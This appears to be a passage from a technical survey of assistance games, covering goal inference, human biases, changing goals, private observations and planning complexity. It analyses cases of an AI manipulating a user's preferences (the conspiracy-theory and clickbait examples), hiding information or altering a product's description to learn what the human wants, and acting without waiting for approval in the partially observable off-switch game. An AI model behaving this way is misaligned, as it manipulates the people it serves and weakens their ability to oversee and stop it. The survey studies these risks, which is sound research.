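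This mixture hurts a pragmatic assistant more than a literal one. When Milli and Dragan simulated teachers who followed the teaching model only 70% of the time, the pragmatic assistant's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal assistant's hardly changed. At 90%, the pragmatic assistant would still have been more accurate than the literal one. With real teachers it did slightly worse than the literal one, so those people must have departed from the model in other ways too.

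Malik and colleagues' pilot study was more favourable to pragmatic assistants. Twelve people, ten of them with technical backgrounds, cooked with both kinds of virtual robot. Over all the tasks, the pragmatic robot was only marginally more successful (p = 0.08). It was clearly better with five recipes but no better with two, three or four. The five-recipe result rests on only 12 attempts per robot, one by each person. Ten of the twelve preferred the pragmatic robot. However, the experimenters had told participants which robot was designed to assume they would teach it, so the study provides little evidence about people who don't know what an assistant assumes.

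Milli and Dragan suggest building assistants that are easier to teach, instead of ones that rely on a detailed theory of teaching. The results from the simulated kitchen support this, since most of the benefit there came from the human's teaching.

### Partners with different starting beliefs

Two partners who both plan perfectly can still misunderstand each other if they start from different beliefs. Suppose a human wants one of three dishes and can only nod or wave to tell the assistant which to make. The assistant's prior is 0.5 for soup, 0.3 for a sandwich and 0.2 for a salad, and these probabilities are correct. The best code covers the two most likely dishes, so the assistant takes a nod to mean soup and a wave to mean a sandwich. If the human uses the same code, the pair succeeds 80% of the time. But if the human thinks that salad is more likely than a sandwich, and that the assistant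 agrees, the human will wave for salad and nod for soup or a sandwich. The pair then succeeds only when the human wants soup, which is 50% of the time.

The reduction to a POMDP fails in this case because it needs a belief that both partners can calculate. A planner could treat the assistant's prior as private information, but then the human would no longer know everything relevant, so Malik and colleagues' faster update wouldn't apply.

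A wrong prior matters less in some problems. In a helper-action MDP, a wrong prior that gives the true goal some probability only raises the limit on rejected offers. In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's block-building game, a perfectly rational pedagogic human uses the same two signals for any prior that gives both shapes some probability, so the partners don't need to agree on how likely each shape is.

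A prior that leaves out the true goal is more dangerous, because no evidence can raise a probability of zero. The assistant may also become confident in a wrong answer. In *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, De Peuter and Kaski (2022) saw signs of this in simulations where the assistants could track only a sample of the possible reward functions. Late in the task, the assistants had little uncertainty but still made large errors about the reward.

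Wrong guesses annoy people as well as wasting their time. In the user study from *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), people steered a robot with help from several systems, one of which "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal". Eleven of the 12 participants preferred the study's own method, which tracks many possible goals at once, and the twelfth preferred to steer without help. The study compared complete systems, so it doesn't show how much of the preference came from the systems' assumptions about goals.

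### Telling goals from biases

In a hidden-goal MDP, the human can choose poor actions, but the assistant must know the rule that connects the human's goals to their actions. Without that rule, it can't update its belief about the goal or use the entropy bound on rejected offers. It has to infer both the goal and the rule from the same behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can't separate a person's reward function from their decision rule. A decision rule D turns a reward function R into a policy, and any pair (D, R) for which D(R) = π explains the observed policy π. For example, a cook who always salts the soup may like salt and choose well, hate salt and always choose the worst option, or have no preferences and salt everything anyway. Every reward function is compatible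 with π, because a decision rule could ignore the reward function and always produce π. More observation doesn't help, because the result holds even if the assistant knows π perfectly.

If an assistant knows nothing about the person's decision rule, then whatever it does, some reward function consistent with the person's behaviour makes its regret at least half of the largest regret possible. Suppose the assistant must press one of two buttons, each worth between −1 and 1. Pressing the wrong one can lead to a regret of 2. Tossing a coin keeps the average regret to at most 1, and no other policy offers a better guarantee.

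Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both D and R. Every explanation has to reproduce π, so none can be much simpler than π. The explanation in which the cook has no preferences and just follows π is about that simple. They argue that a realistic account of someone's goals and biases is more complicated. There is also an opposite account of nearly the same length, in which the person has the reverse goals and always chooses what they want least. The argument depends on using a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which the realistic account is the shortest.

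The assistant therefore needs some assumption about people that it can't get from watching them. Designers can get one by studying people whose goals they already know. Ho and colleagues assigned each participant a goal, and a designer could use data from studies like this to train a model of how people with a given goal behave. The model would help with unknown goals only if people pursue their own goals the same way they pursue assigned ones.

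A model that predicts behaviour better may still be worse at inferring goals, as Milli and Dragan show with a small example, adapted here to a kitchen. Suppose there are nine recorded choices. In three, the person wanted a sandwich and picked bread twice and meat once. In the other six, the person wanted soup and picked meat twice and tomato four times. One model matches these frequencies exactly. A second swaps the probabilities of meat and tomato when the person wants soup, so it predicts the choices less well.

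If the assistant starts with equal odds on the two dishes and sees the person pick meat, the accurate model leaves the odds unchanged. The inaccurate one gives soup a probability of 2/3, which is correct because two of the three people who picked meat wanted soup. Its error cancels, by chance, the error in the starting odds. If the assistant had started with a probability of 2/3 for soup, matching the share of people who want it, the accurate model would also have given 2/3. Improving one part of a wrong model can therefore make the whole worse. When Milli and Dragan gave the pragmatic assistant a model that predicted real teachers much better, the assistant's accuracy didn't improve.

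### Which errors do no harm?

Some wrong assumptions about behaviour still lead to a useful answer. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) consider a learner with unlimited data that looks for a reward function that fits the data under its assumed decision rule. They ask when this function has the same best policies as the true one, and when it ranks all policies in the same order.

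A learner that assumes people always act optimally can't tolerate any error in that assumption. A learner that assumes people are noisily rational, meaning they are more likely to take better actions, can tolerate much more. It still finds the best policies if, in every situation, the real person has some chance of taking each action and is most likely to take the best ones. But it ranks all policies correctly only if its sole error is in β, the number that measures how rational the person is.

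The noisily rational model works less well for habits than for random mistakes, because mistakes made out of habit add evidence in the same direction, while random ones tend to cancel out. Suppose a cook likes salt but always forgets it, and that the right choice about salt is worth 1 more than the wrong one. With β = 1, the model gives the right choice a probability of 73%. Each unsalted meal then multiplies the odds that the cook dislikes salt by e, or about 2.7. After five meals, an assistant that started with equal odds is 99.3% sure of the wrong goal.

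An error that is harmless for a learner with unlimited data can still mislead an assistant that has to act early. If β is 1 but the assistant assumes it is 3, a single choice between bread and tomato, with the same values, can raise the assistant's belief from 50% to 95%, when the choice justifies only 73%. The assistant may then stop watching for evidence and start on the wrong dish.

Skalse and Abate also show that, under nearly all natural models of behavior, a learner isn't guaranteed to find the best policies if it misjudges how much people discount the future or how actions affect the world. Suppose a bowl of plain soup is worth 5 now, a simmered one is worth 8 but takes another step, and the person values a reward half as much if it comes one step later. The person then chooses as if the simmered soup were worth 4, and a learner that assumes people don't discount the future takes 4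 as the soup's true value. If both soups are later ready at once, the learner serves the plain one.

That theorem concerns exact agreement. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) looks instead at the size of errors, and found that very mild errors in the behavioural model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward function.

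### Putting biases into the hidden state

If designers can list the biases a person might have, the assistant can infer them together with the goal. Let φ be the person's bias and Φ the set of possible biases. The assistant keeps a belief about both:

b′(θ, φ) ∝ π(a₁ | s, θ, φ) b(θ, φ).

The human's behaviour again follows a known rule that depends on something hidden and unchanging, so the problem is an ordinary hidden-goal MDP with |Θ| × |Φ| combined goals. The same planning methods apply.

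The drawback is a much larger belief. With four dishes and ten biases that a person may or may not have, the assistant must track 4 × 2¹⁰ = 4,096 combinations instead of four. It may also take longer to learn what it needs. If all the combinations are equally likely and the person otherwise fits the helper-action model, the limit on rejected offers rises from two to twelve.

De Peuter and Kaski tested this approach with simulated people planning a day trip from 100 possible stops. The assistant could suggest stops, and the person decided whether to add them. About half of the simulated people had an anchoring bias and refused to consider any stop more than 500 metres from their current route. An assistant that inferred whether a person had this bias did significantly better after 11 interactions than assistants that assumed everyone had it or assumed nobody did.

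The example also shows how an assistant can separate some goals from biases. A person who rejects a distant museum may dislike museums or may be anchored to their route. The assistant can suggest stops that bring the route closer to the museum, then suggest the museum again. This works because the model allows only a few explanations for a rejection. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem doesn't apply because the model leaves out the person who always chooses what they want least. However, the designer made that exclusion without evidence from behaviour.

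Giving advice also limits the damage from wrong inferences, because the person can reject bad suggestions. In De Peuter and Kaski's second test, simulated managers decided how much of three products to make. They scored 124 on average without help and 186 with advice. An assistant that first watched them and then took over scored 166 at best. De Peuter and Kaski didn't test people with biases missing from the assistant's list, and doubt anyone could write a perfect list for real humans.

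### People who don't know what they want

An assistance game assumes that people know their goal in the sense that they can act on it, so people who can't describe what they want may still meet this assumption. But the game also assumes they know how much each action would help. De Peuter and Kaski cite evidence that people who misunderstand a problem may reject advice that is in their interest. An assistant that ignores this possibility will treat the rejection as evidence about their goal.

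People who are still discovering their tastes create a different computational problem. Suppose a person samples a dish five times and privately finds each sample good or bad. There are 2⁵ = 32 possible histories. A prescription for the person assigns one of four actions to each history, so there are 4³², or about 18 billion billion, possible prescriptions. Malik and colleagues' shortcut doesn't help because it requires a person who knows the goal.

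The problem is easier if only the number of good samples matters, because there are then six private situations and 4⁶ = 4,096 prescriptions. If the assistant can see whether the human enjoys each sample, nothing is private, so both partners are equally uncertain and a single planner can choose their actions as in a POMDP. An assistant that asks "Did you like it?" may therefore simplify the planning as well as learn about the goal.

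### Goals that change

Suppose the assistant is certain that the human wants soup, but the human has a 10% chance of switching between soup and a sandwich at each step. Without new evidence, the probability of soup falls to 0.9 after one step and 0.82 after two, and approaches one half. The method that lists every set of remaining goals therefore stops working.

The bound on rejected offers also gets weaker when goals change. If there are eight equally likely goals and the person's goal is fixed, they reject at most three offers. If they announce a new goal every ten steps, they may reject three offers for each goal, or 30 in a hundred steps. If the changes are unannounced, the assistant must also work out when they happen. And if goals can change in response to the help in the worst possible way, no learner is guaranteed to keep up with them.

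If goals change by themselves, the coordinator's method can still work. The human knows the current goal, so the hidden state consists of the world state and that goal, and it doesn't grow over time. The planner needs only the probabilities of each change and a rule for scoring each combination of world state and goal. An obvious rule is to score each step by the goal the human has at that moment.

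This scoring rule fails when the assistant can influence the goal. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob would hate this at first, so the first showing scores −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each later showing at 100. Over three steps the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. With any horizon longer than two steps, the best policy under this rule is to convert Bob and keep him converted.

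A planner can add Bob's current goal to the state and predict exactly how it will change, but the mathematics doesn't determine whether to judge the outcome by his original goal or his new one. An assistance game with a fixed θ assumes that his goal never changes, so it leaves out this decision, which is the most important one. More computing power can't help, because there is no agreed quantity to maximize.

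Scoring everything by the person's initial goal causes other problems. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the assistant first learns his goal, this rule makes the assistant keep him one, even if he later changes his mind. The rule can also lead the assistant to influence people in ways they come to regret. Derek, for example, longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his initial goal pushes him into poetry and keeps him there.

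Making the assistant short-sighted doesn't reliably prevent manipulation. An assistant that plans only one step ahead has no incentive to convert Bob, since the first step scores −100. But it has an incentive to show clickbait, which people enjoy briefly before they lose trust in the recommendations. It would have to plan further ahead to account for that loss.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of scoring the assistant, and all of them have flaws. Under the most cautious, a policy is acceptable only if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every goal the person might come to have. This avoids choosing between the two Bobs, but in Bob's case the only acceptable policy is to do nothing, so an assistant held to this standard may not be much help. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory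 of whose preferences should count. Their examples are constructed, so they don't show how often real assistants change what people want.

### Help that changes how people behave

Even if a person's goal stays the same, help can change how well they pursue it. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, studied 33 people flying a simulated racing drone through gates. An AI coach shared control of the drone and adjusted how much it intervened. After 40 minutes of training, lap times had fallen by an average of 27.9% with this coach, compared with 11.3% and 6.2% with two other coaching methods. An assistant that assumed the pilots' behaviour was fixed would have had an outdated model of them by the end of training, partly because of its own help.

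The usual reduction for assistance games doesn't apply to this coach because the coach and pilot don't share a reward. The pilot wants to fly well now, even with help, but the coach is scored on how well the pilot would fly alone. Wang and colleagues still get a POMDP by treating the pilot as part of the environment. The hidden state includes the pilot's skill, which rises or falls with certain probabilities after successes and failures. They had to assume the form of these probabilities, and they varied the details during training so that the coach would work with different kinds of learner.

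The coach doesn't have to infer what the pilot wants, so it avoids the problem of separating goals from biases. This is possible only because drone racing has a known measure of success. The coach's designers also decided that future independence matters more than help today, so a pilot who just wanted to get through the gates would have been better off with an ordinary assistant.

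## What happens when part of the world is hidden too?

A cook can smell something burning, while a kitchen robot may have only a thermometer reading. When each partner privately observes part of the world, the human's goal is no longer the only hidden information. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues) studies this more general game. It extends an assistance game with a set of observations for each partner, Ω₁ and Ω₂, and a table O(o₁, o₂ | s′, a₁, a₂) that gives the probability of each pair of observations. The worst-case complexity then rises from PSPACE to NEXP.

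### How private observations undo the reduction

The coordinator's problem stayed small in an assistance game because the human's private information was a single goal that never changed, but private observations accumulate. Suppose two partners share a kitchen with two possible dishes, and each partner has three actions. Both see the counter and each other's actions. At the start of every step, the human also smells whether the pan is burning and the assistant reads whether the oven is hot, but neither learns what the other has observed.

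| | Only the goal is private | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human's private situations | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Assistant's private situations | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Hidden states for each state of the world | 2 | 8 | 32 | 128 |
| Pairs of prescriptions | 27 | 729 | 531,441 | About 282 billion |

At step 2, the human could have either goal and any of four sequences of smells, which makes eight situations. The assistant could have any of four sequences of readings. A prescription assigns one of three actions to each situation, so the coordinator chooses among 3⁸ × 3⁴ = 531,441 pairs. The partners can't discard the first smell and the first reading, because they may still be evidence about the oven and about what the other partner is likely to do.

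Malik and colleagues' faster update doesn't solve the problem. When the assistant had no private readings, the update had to compare 81 two-step plans. Now each plan must also specify what to do after each reading, which raises the number to 3¹⁴, or nearly 4.8 million. The update also relies on the human knowing the full state, which now includes the oven.

### Who sees what

Hidden facts add much less difficulty if the partners have the same evidence about them. If both read the same thermometer, its readings are common information, and a single shared belief covers both the oven and the goal. The human's prescription still needs only one action per goal, however long the task lasts.

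The problem also stays manageable if the human sees the whole world and everything the assistant observes. The human's past views add nothing to the current one, so the human's private information is just the current state and the goal. With 125 possible counters and two dishes, a prescription has 250 entries at every step. This is the setting in which Malik and colleagues' update works.

In both situations, planning remains in PSPACE for horizons shorter than the number of states, because the planner can search the common histories one branch at a time, as in an ordinary assistance game. This result is a derivation, not a published theorem. If the human has extra clues but can't see everything, those clues accumulate as they do in the table, but only for the human. The full growth occurs when each partner observes something that the other doesn't.

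### Why a helpful assistant might hide things

Private information also changes how an assistant should help. Emmons and colleagues ask whether an assistant that shares the human's goals would ever choose to show the human less. They call an action observation-interfering if another action has the same effect on the world and the reward but gives the human a more informative observation.

In one example, a human wants to install a software package that comes in ten versions. A list shows which versions are available, but only some of those work with the rest of the system. The assistant knows which ones work, but it can only delete entries from the list. The best plan is for it to delete the incompatible versions and let the human pick from what is left. Every optimal pair of policies in this game requires the assistant to interfere.

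Whether the human ends up less informed depends on whether they know the assistant's policy. If they do, they learn from the shortened list which versions are compatible, which they couldn't have learned from the full list. Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for whole policies, and prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies that avoids this kind of interference. They also show that a human who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate probabilities about the world, even if the assistant interferes.

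The assistant may also interfere to learn the human's goal. In another example, a human choosing between two computers cares a lot about whether a computer is built for graphics processing, and only slightly about the brand of its main processor. If neither computer is built for graphics, the human's choice reveals only the brand preference. The assistant can alter one computer's description so that it seems built for graphics, watch which computer the human picks, and use what it learns when it later chooses a computer for the human. The two could avoid this trick by using a code in which picking the first computer means "I prefer graphics", but few people would think of choosing that way.

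A third reason is that people make mistakes. Suppose a human must choose between two settings, one worth nothing and the other worth either 1 or 7 with equal odds. A long manual reveals the exact values, while a short summary reveals only which setting is better. If the human is noisily rational with β = 1, the expected reward is 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual. The manual does worse because a human who learns that only 1 is at stake is more likely to choose the worthless setting, whereas a human who reads the summary always chooses as if the average value, 4, were at stake.

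These motives disappear under fairly clear conditions:

- If the human observes everything the assistant does, some optimal pair involves no interfering actions.
- The same is true if the assistant can send the human unlimited free messages.
- If messages can go both ways, the human can also choose naturally, without using choices as a code.

All three results assume that the human plays their part in the optimal plan. For any level of random error, Emmons and colleagues construct a game in which the best assistant interferes even though nobody has private information. They also doubt that free messages are realistic, since reading takes time and people may misunderstand what they read.

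Their experiment measures the trade-off in a simulated shop with five products. Each product's value is the sum of two numbers drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. The assistant sees the second number for some products and can hide up to four products. The simulated human sees the first number for every product that isn't hidden, tends to pick products with high visible numbers, and doesn't consider why the others are hidden.

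With two private numbers, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five products when the human chose almost at random. Under the game's rules, a random choice among all five is worth 1 on average, while the assistant's best guess is worth about 1.21. But a perfectly careful human who sees all five can expect 1.33, so showing that human only one product does harm. In the simulations, an assistant with no private numbers never gained from hiding anything, and assistants that saw more numbers gained from hiding more products. No real people took part, and real shoppers might notice that products were missing.

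### When should the assistant ask first?

An assistant that knows something the human doesn't may also have less reason to wait for permission. In the off-switch game, an assistant considering an action can take it, switch itself off, or wait for the human, who then either approves the action or switches the assistant off. In the original 2017 version, the human is rational and knows everything relevant, so the assistant loses nothing by always waiting. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), the human and the assistant each make observations that the other doesn't see.

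In their main example, a human wants to delete some files. Only the human knows which version of the operating system is running, and only the assistant knows whether the code for the job is of a legacy or a modern type. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code leads to these rewards, and not running it is worth 0:

| System | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
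| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human should approve only on version 2.0, for an expected reward of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, the expected reward rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Partners who could pool what they know would get 2, so most of the loss from separate information comes from always waiting.

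The assistant can always wait without loss if its observations are redundant, meaning that they add no information about the world to the human's. If the human's observations are redundant instead, the assistant never needs to wait. Garber and colleagues show that giving the human more information can move the best plan away from waiting, although these two extremes make the opposite seem natural.

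Their counterexample has three equally likely versions of the system and two equally likely types of code:

| System | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

A human who sees only the first digit of the version can't tell 1.0 from 1.1. In the best plan, the assistant always waits for approval and the human approves only on 2.0. This plan is worth 1. If the human sees the full version number, always waiting is worth 7/6, but the partners can get 4/3 if the assistant runs code A immediately and waits only with code B. When the assistant waits, the human can then infer that the code is type B, and so refuse on 1.0 and approve on 1.1. The extra digit makes this information useful, but the human gets it only if the assistant sometimes doesn't wait.

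Limited communication can have a similar effect. In some games, letting the assistant send one more kind of message changes the best plan from always waiting to almost never waiting. But if the assistant can report its whole observation, always waiting is optimal again.

Better information and more messages never lower the expected reward of the best plan, so an assistant that waits less in these examples serves the human better as measured by expected reward. Garber and colleagues point out that this measure may leave out part of what people want, including the ability to stop the assistant. Their model also has only one round and no penalty for asking.

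Finding the best pair of policies is NP-hard even in this one-round game. If the human ignores what the assistant's question implies, the best pair can be found in polynomial time, because the planner can work out the human's decisions and then the assistant's best replies. But more information can make a human who does this worse off, which never happens to partners who plan together.

### Keeping the visible part out of the belief

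The growth of private histories is a worst case, and several structures limit it. The mildest is mixed observability. The state splits into a visible part x and a hidden part y, and the planner keeps a belief about y only. After action a leads to a visible x′ and an observation o, the update given in *Belief-Grounded Networks for Accelerated Robot Learning under Partial Observability* (2020) is

b′(y′) ∝ O(o | x′, y′, a) Σ T(x′ | x, y, a) T(y′ | x, y, a, x′) b(y), summing over y.

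With 125 visible counters, two dishes and four possible contents of the fridge, the belief has 8 entries instead of 1,000. The update then combines 8 × 8 = 64 pairs of hidden states instead of a million.

The problem has this form when the human follows a fixed rule, because the assistant sees the counter but not the goal. The hidden part can also include other facts about the human. *Learning to Trust* (2025), for example, uses the model for a planner that receives suggestions from someone whose reliability it doesn't know. But writing a problem in this form doesn't guarantee that it is tractable. *FHHOP* (2012) notes that any POMDP can be written this way, if necessary with nothing in the visible part. With two planners, the split also doesn't remove the main difficulty unless both receive the same clues about y.

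### When one partner knows everything the other knows

Hierarchical sharing removes private information from one side. The partners form a ranking in which each knows everything that those below know. With two partners, the less informed one's private information p₂ must be a function of the other's:

p₂ = f(p₁).

The better-informed partner then always knows what the other has seen. A planner can find the better-informed partner's best reply to each action the less informed partner could take, as long as the choice doesn't also affect what either partner will later infer. *Solving Hierarchical Information-Sharing Dec-POMDPs* (2024) shows that planners can also merge some histories. If two histories have the same best actions, they still do after the same further action and observation are added to both, so the planner can treat them as one.

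A human who can check the assistant's camera feed and logs at any time would meet this condition in principle. In practice people don't read everything, so the assistant would still know things the human doesn't. If the condition were reversed, the assistant would have to know everything the human knows, including the goal, and would have nothing left to learn.

### When observations reveal enough

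Even with a single planner and no private information, POMDPs are hard because the best action may depend on the distant past. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, found a condition that makes old observations dispensable. A POMDP is γ-observable if, at every step and for any two beliefs b and b′,

Σ |P(o | b) − P(o | b′)| ≥ γ × Σ |b(s) − b′(s)|,

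where the first sum is over observations and the second over states. Different beliefs about the world must lead to noticeably different predictions about the next observation.

Suppose the state is only the dish the human wants, and the human glances at one ingredient at each step. A human who wants a sandwich glances at bread, meat and tomato with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and one who wants soup with probabilities 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. The absolute differences between these probabilities sum to 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 1. The same sum for a belief certain of sandwich and a belief certain of soup is 2, so γ is 1/2 = 0.5.

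Under this condition, a wrong starting belief fades quickly on average, so a plan can depend on only a recent window of actions and observations. Golowich and colleagues get within ε of the best reward in time

H × (|Ω| × |A|)^(C log(|S|H/ε)/γ⁴),

where C is a constant. This is quasi-polynomial, because the exponent grows only as a logarithm. For a problem of size 1,000, a typical quasi-polynomial such as n^(log₂ n) is about 10³⁰, compared with 10³⁰¹ for 2ⁿ. They also show that no polynomial-time algorithm exists if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. This widely believed hypothesis holds that a standard NP-complete problem takes exponential time.

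With γ = 0.5, the guarantee is only that the error in a wrong starting belief shrinks by at least 1/16 per step on average, so a tenfold reduction could take 36 steps. Halving γ multiplies the exponent in the running time by 16.

A person's behaviour may not meet the condition. The condition requires at least as many possible observations as states, so four kinds of glance can't distinguish five dishes. It also has to hold at every step, and it fails whenever people with different goals would behave alike, as they do at the start of many recipes. Cooking actions fit the model less well than glances because they change the world, and the theorem assumes that observations don't.

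Planning can be hard even when every two goals lead to different behaviour. Suppose someone who wants toast always glances at the bread, someone who wants salad always glances at the tomato, and someone who wants a sandwich glances at each half the time. A planner can tell any two of these people apart, but an even mix of people who want toast and people who want salad would produce the same glances as people who want a sandwich. Golowich and colleagues prove that planning can take more than quasi-polynomial time when the only guarantee is that any two states can be told apart, again assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

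*Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) gives a newer condition that covers this example. It calls a POMDP ρ-decodable if some rule for guessing the state from the latest observation is right with probability at least ρ, whatever the true state is. For toast, salad and sandwich, the rule could guess sandwich half the time and otherwise guess toast after a glance at the bread or salad after a glance at the tomato. This rule is right half the time for each dish, so ρ is at least 0.5. In the earlier example with soup and sandwich, the best rule achieves 0.72.

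The planner never learns which guesses are right, but at least one recent guess is very likely to be. With ρ = 0.72, the chance of five wrong guesses in a row is at most 0.28⁵, or about 0.2%. If the planner knew when the last right guess occurred, it could start from that state and work out its current belief from what happened afterwards. Since it doesn't know, it keeps a short window of history and a probability for each possible time of the last right guess. This is enough to plan in quasi-polynomial time for any fixed ρ, even if the effects of old observations never fade.

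Every γ-observable POMDP is also decodable, with ρ at least a constant times γ². Decodability is also easier to check, because a linear program finds the best ρ in polynomial time, while finding the best γ is NP-hard. Dobson and colleagues note that the same lower bound applies, so decodability doesn't allow polynomial-time planning either.

Assistance problems with many goals meet the condition only weakly. A uniform guess is right with probability 1/|S|, so every problem is decodable to some degree, but ρ can't exceed the number of observations divided by |S|, the number of states. With 30 recipes and four kinds of glance, ρ is at most 4/30, or about 0.13. The running time's exponent is proportional to 1/ρ, so the exponent is over five times as large here as in the soup and sandwich example.

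### Two planners with informative observations

Both results are about one planner, so they suit an assistant whose human follows a fixed rule. Liu and Zhang extend the first to several partners who share information. They require γ-observability only of the partners' combined observations, so one partner may see very little alone. They also require the common belief not to depend on the partners' past policies. For any policies g and g′ that could have led to the common information c,

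P(s, p₁, p₂ | c, g) = P(s, p₁, p₂ | c, g′).

Finally, the planner has to choose the best pair of prescriptions at each step. This is NP-hard in general, even for two partners, but takes polynomial time if the sharing is hierarchical. It is also easy if only one partner at a time affects the world, or if each partner has a separate part of the world, provided the reward splits into a separate term for each partner.

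In one pattern that qualifies, the human sees the assistant's observations immediately, the assistant sees the human's observations one step later, and both see all past actions. A quasi-polynomial algorithm can then find a plan within ε of the best one.

A hidden goal violates the requirement about past policies, because what the assistant learns from an action depends on the human's policy. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the learning that assistance games are about. It can still apply after the human has stated the goal, if the partners then keep each other informed about the fridge and the oven with only a short delay.

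Keeping each other informed takes effort, and deciding what to report can itself be hard. If the assistant mentions the oven only when it is hot, its silence means the oven is cool, so the partners must again design a code. Liu and colleagues prove that planning is NP-hard when the decision to share can depend on private information, even in problems that are otherwise well structured. They avoid this hardness by letting the decision depend only on common information. For example, the partners might agree to report the oven's temperature after every third step.

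Liu and colleagues tested this approach on two small benchmark problems, in which the partners shared everything after one step and could share sooner for a penalty to their score. In one problem, over four steps, partners who never shared early scored 1.32, and partners who shared everything early without a penalty scored 1.57. With a small penalty for each item shared, they scored 1.54, and with a penalty ten times as large, they scored 1.33. In the other problem, over ten steps, partners who shared everything early without a penalty scored 0.15, and partners who faced the small penalty scored 1.03. Sharing without a penalty can't make the best plan worse, so the learning algorithm must have failed to find a good plan with so much more information to handle.

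## How do the methods cope with long tasks and many possible goals?

Exact planning becomes impractical as tasks get longer and the number of possible goals grows, even if the goal is the only thing hidden. In the kitchen, where each partner has four actions, there are 16 combinations of actions at each step, so there are about a trillion possible histories of ten steps and about 10²⁴ of twenty. A planner can use a belief in place of the history, but the belief needs a probability for every goal. If the planner considers only beliefs whose probabilities are multiples of 0.1, there are 11 of them with two goals, 92,378 with ten and about 20 million with twenty.

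### Planning far ahead

The finite-horizon results for MDPs, POMDPs and Dec-POMDPs assume the horizon is written in unary, with one mark for each step. The input for a million-step task then has at least a million marks, so an algorithm can take millions of operations and still count as fast. In decimal, the same horizon takes only seven digits, and an algorithm that works through the steps one by one takes time exponential in the number of digits.

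No other algorithm can avoid this in general. *On the Complexity of Value Iteration* (2018) shows that finding an optimal policy for a given horizon is EXP-hard if the horizon is written in binary, even when the decision-maker sees the full state. In practice, this matters only for enormous horizons. A computer can easily work through a million steps of a small MDP, but not 10³⁰ steps, although that number takes only 31 digits to write.

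With an infinite horizon, exact planning in a POMDP is undecidable. *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 1999) proves that no algorithm can always tell whether some plan succeeds with a probability above a given threshold. The proof adapts an older result about probabilistic automata, machines that read a string of letters and move between states with probabilities that depend on each letter. No algorithm can always tell whether some string makes such a machine accept with a high enough probability. A planner that receives no useful observations faces the same problem, with actions in place of letters. The string can be any length, and there is no general way to calculate when to stop searching.

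Accepting an approximate answer doesn't always make a problem solvable. *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) explains that no algorithm can always distinguish a POMDP whose best chance of eventually reaching a target is above 2/3 from one where it is below 1/3.

Discounting makes approximation possible because it limits how much the distant future can matter. If each reward is between 0 and 1 and counts γ times as much for every step of delay, everything after the first n steps is worth at most γⁿ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.95, the first 90 steps account for 99% of the largest possible total, so a planner that solves the problem for only those steps loses at most 1% of that maximum. With γ = 0.99, it needs 459 steps for the same guarantee. The exact question is still undecidable, because even a tiny error can leave it unclear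 whether a plan reaches the threshold. The 90-step problem is also still large, since 90 steps in the kitchen allow about 10¹⁰⁸ histories.

A fixed hidden goal makes approximation possible even without discounting. Fijalkow and colleagues give an algorithm for POMDPs in which a planner that knows the full state at one point can work out every later state from its actions and observations. Hidden-goal MDPs qualify because the assistant sees everything except the goal, and the goal never changes. Roughly, if the partners stay in one part of the world, either the human's behaviour keeps providing evidence that distinguishes the goals, or only finitely many beliefs can arise there. The algorithm is guaranteed to finish, but not to finish quickly.

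### A million goals from twenty features

A person's goal is often a combination of many smaller preferences. Suppose twenty yes-or-no features describe a meal, such as whether it is spicy and whether it contains dairy. There are then 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible goals, and with thirty features there are over a billion. QMDP solves one MDP for each goal. At one second each, this takes 12 days with twenty features and 34 years with thirty. A method that takes time polynomial in the number of goals therefore takes time exponential in the number of features.

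Learning the goal may be much easier than this suggests, since the limit on rejected offers in a helper-action MDP grows only logarithmically with the number of goals. But the short-sighted rule still requires checking every remaining goal to choose each offer.

The assistant could instead store twenty probabilities, one for each feature, but these can't record links that evidence creates between features. Suppose a person has a 1/2 chance of liking mushrooms and, independently, a 1/2 chance of liking cream. They refuse a creamy mushroom soup, which they would have accepted if they liked both. The three remaining combinations are equally likely, so the probability of liking each ingredient is now 1/3. An assistant that stores only these two numbers and multiplies them gives a probability of 1/9 to the person liking both, which the refusal ruled out.

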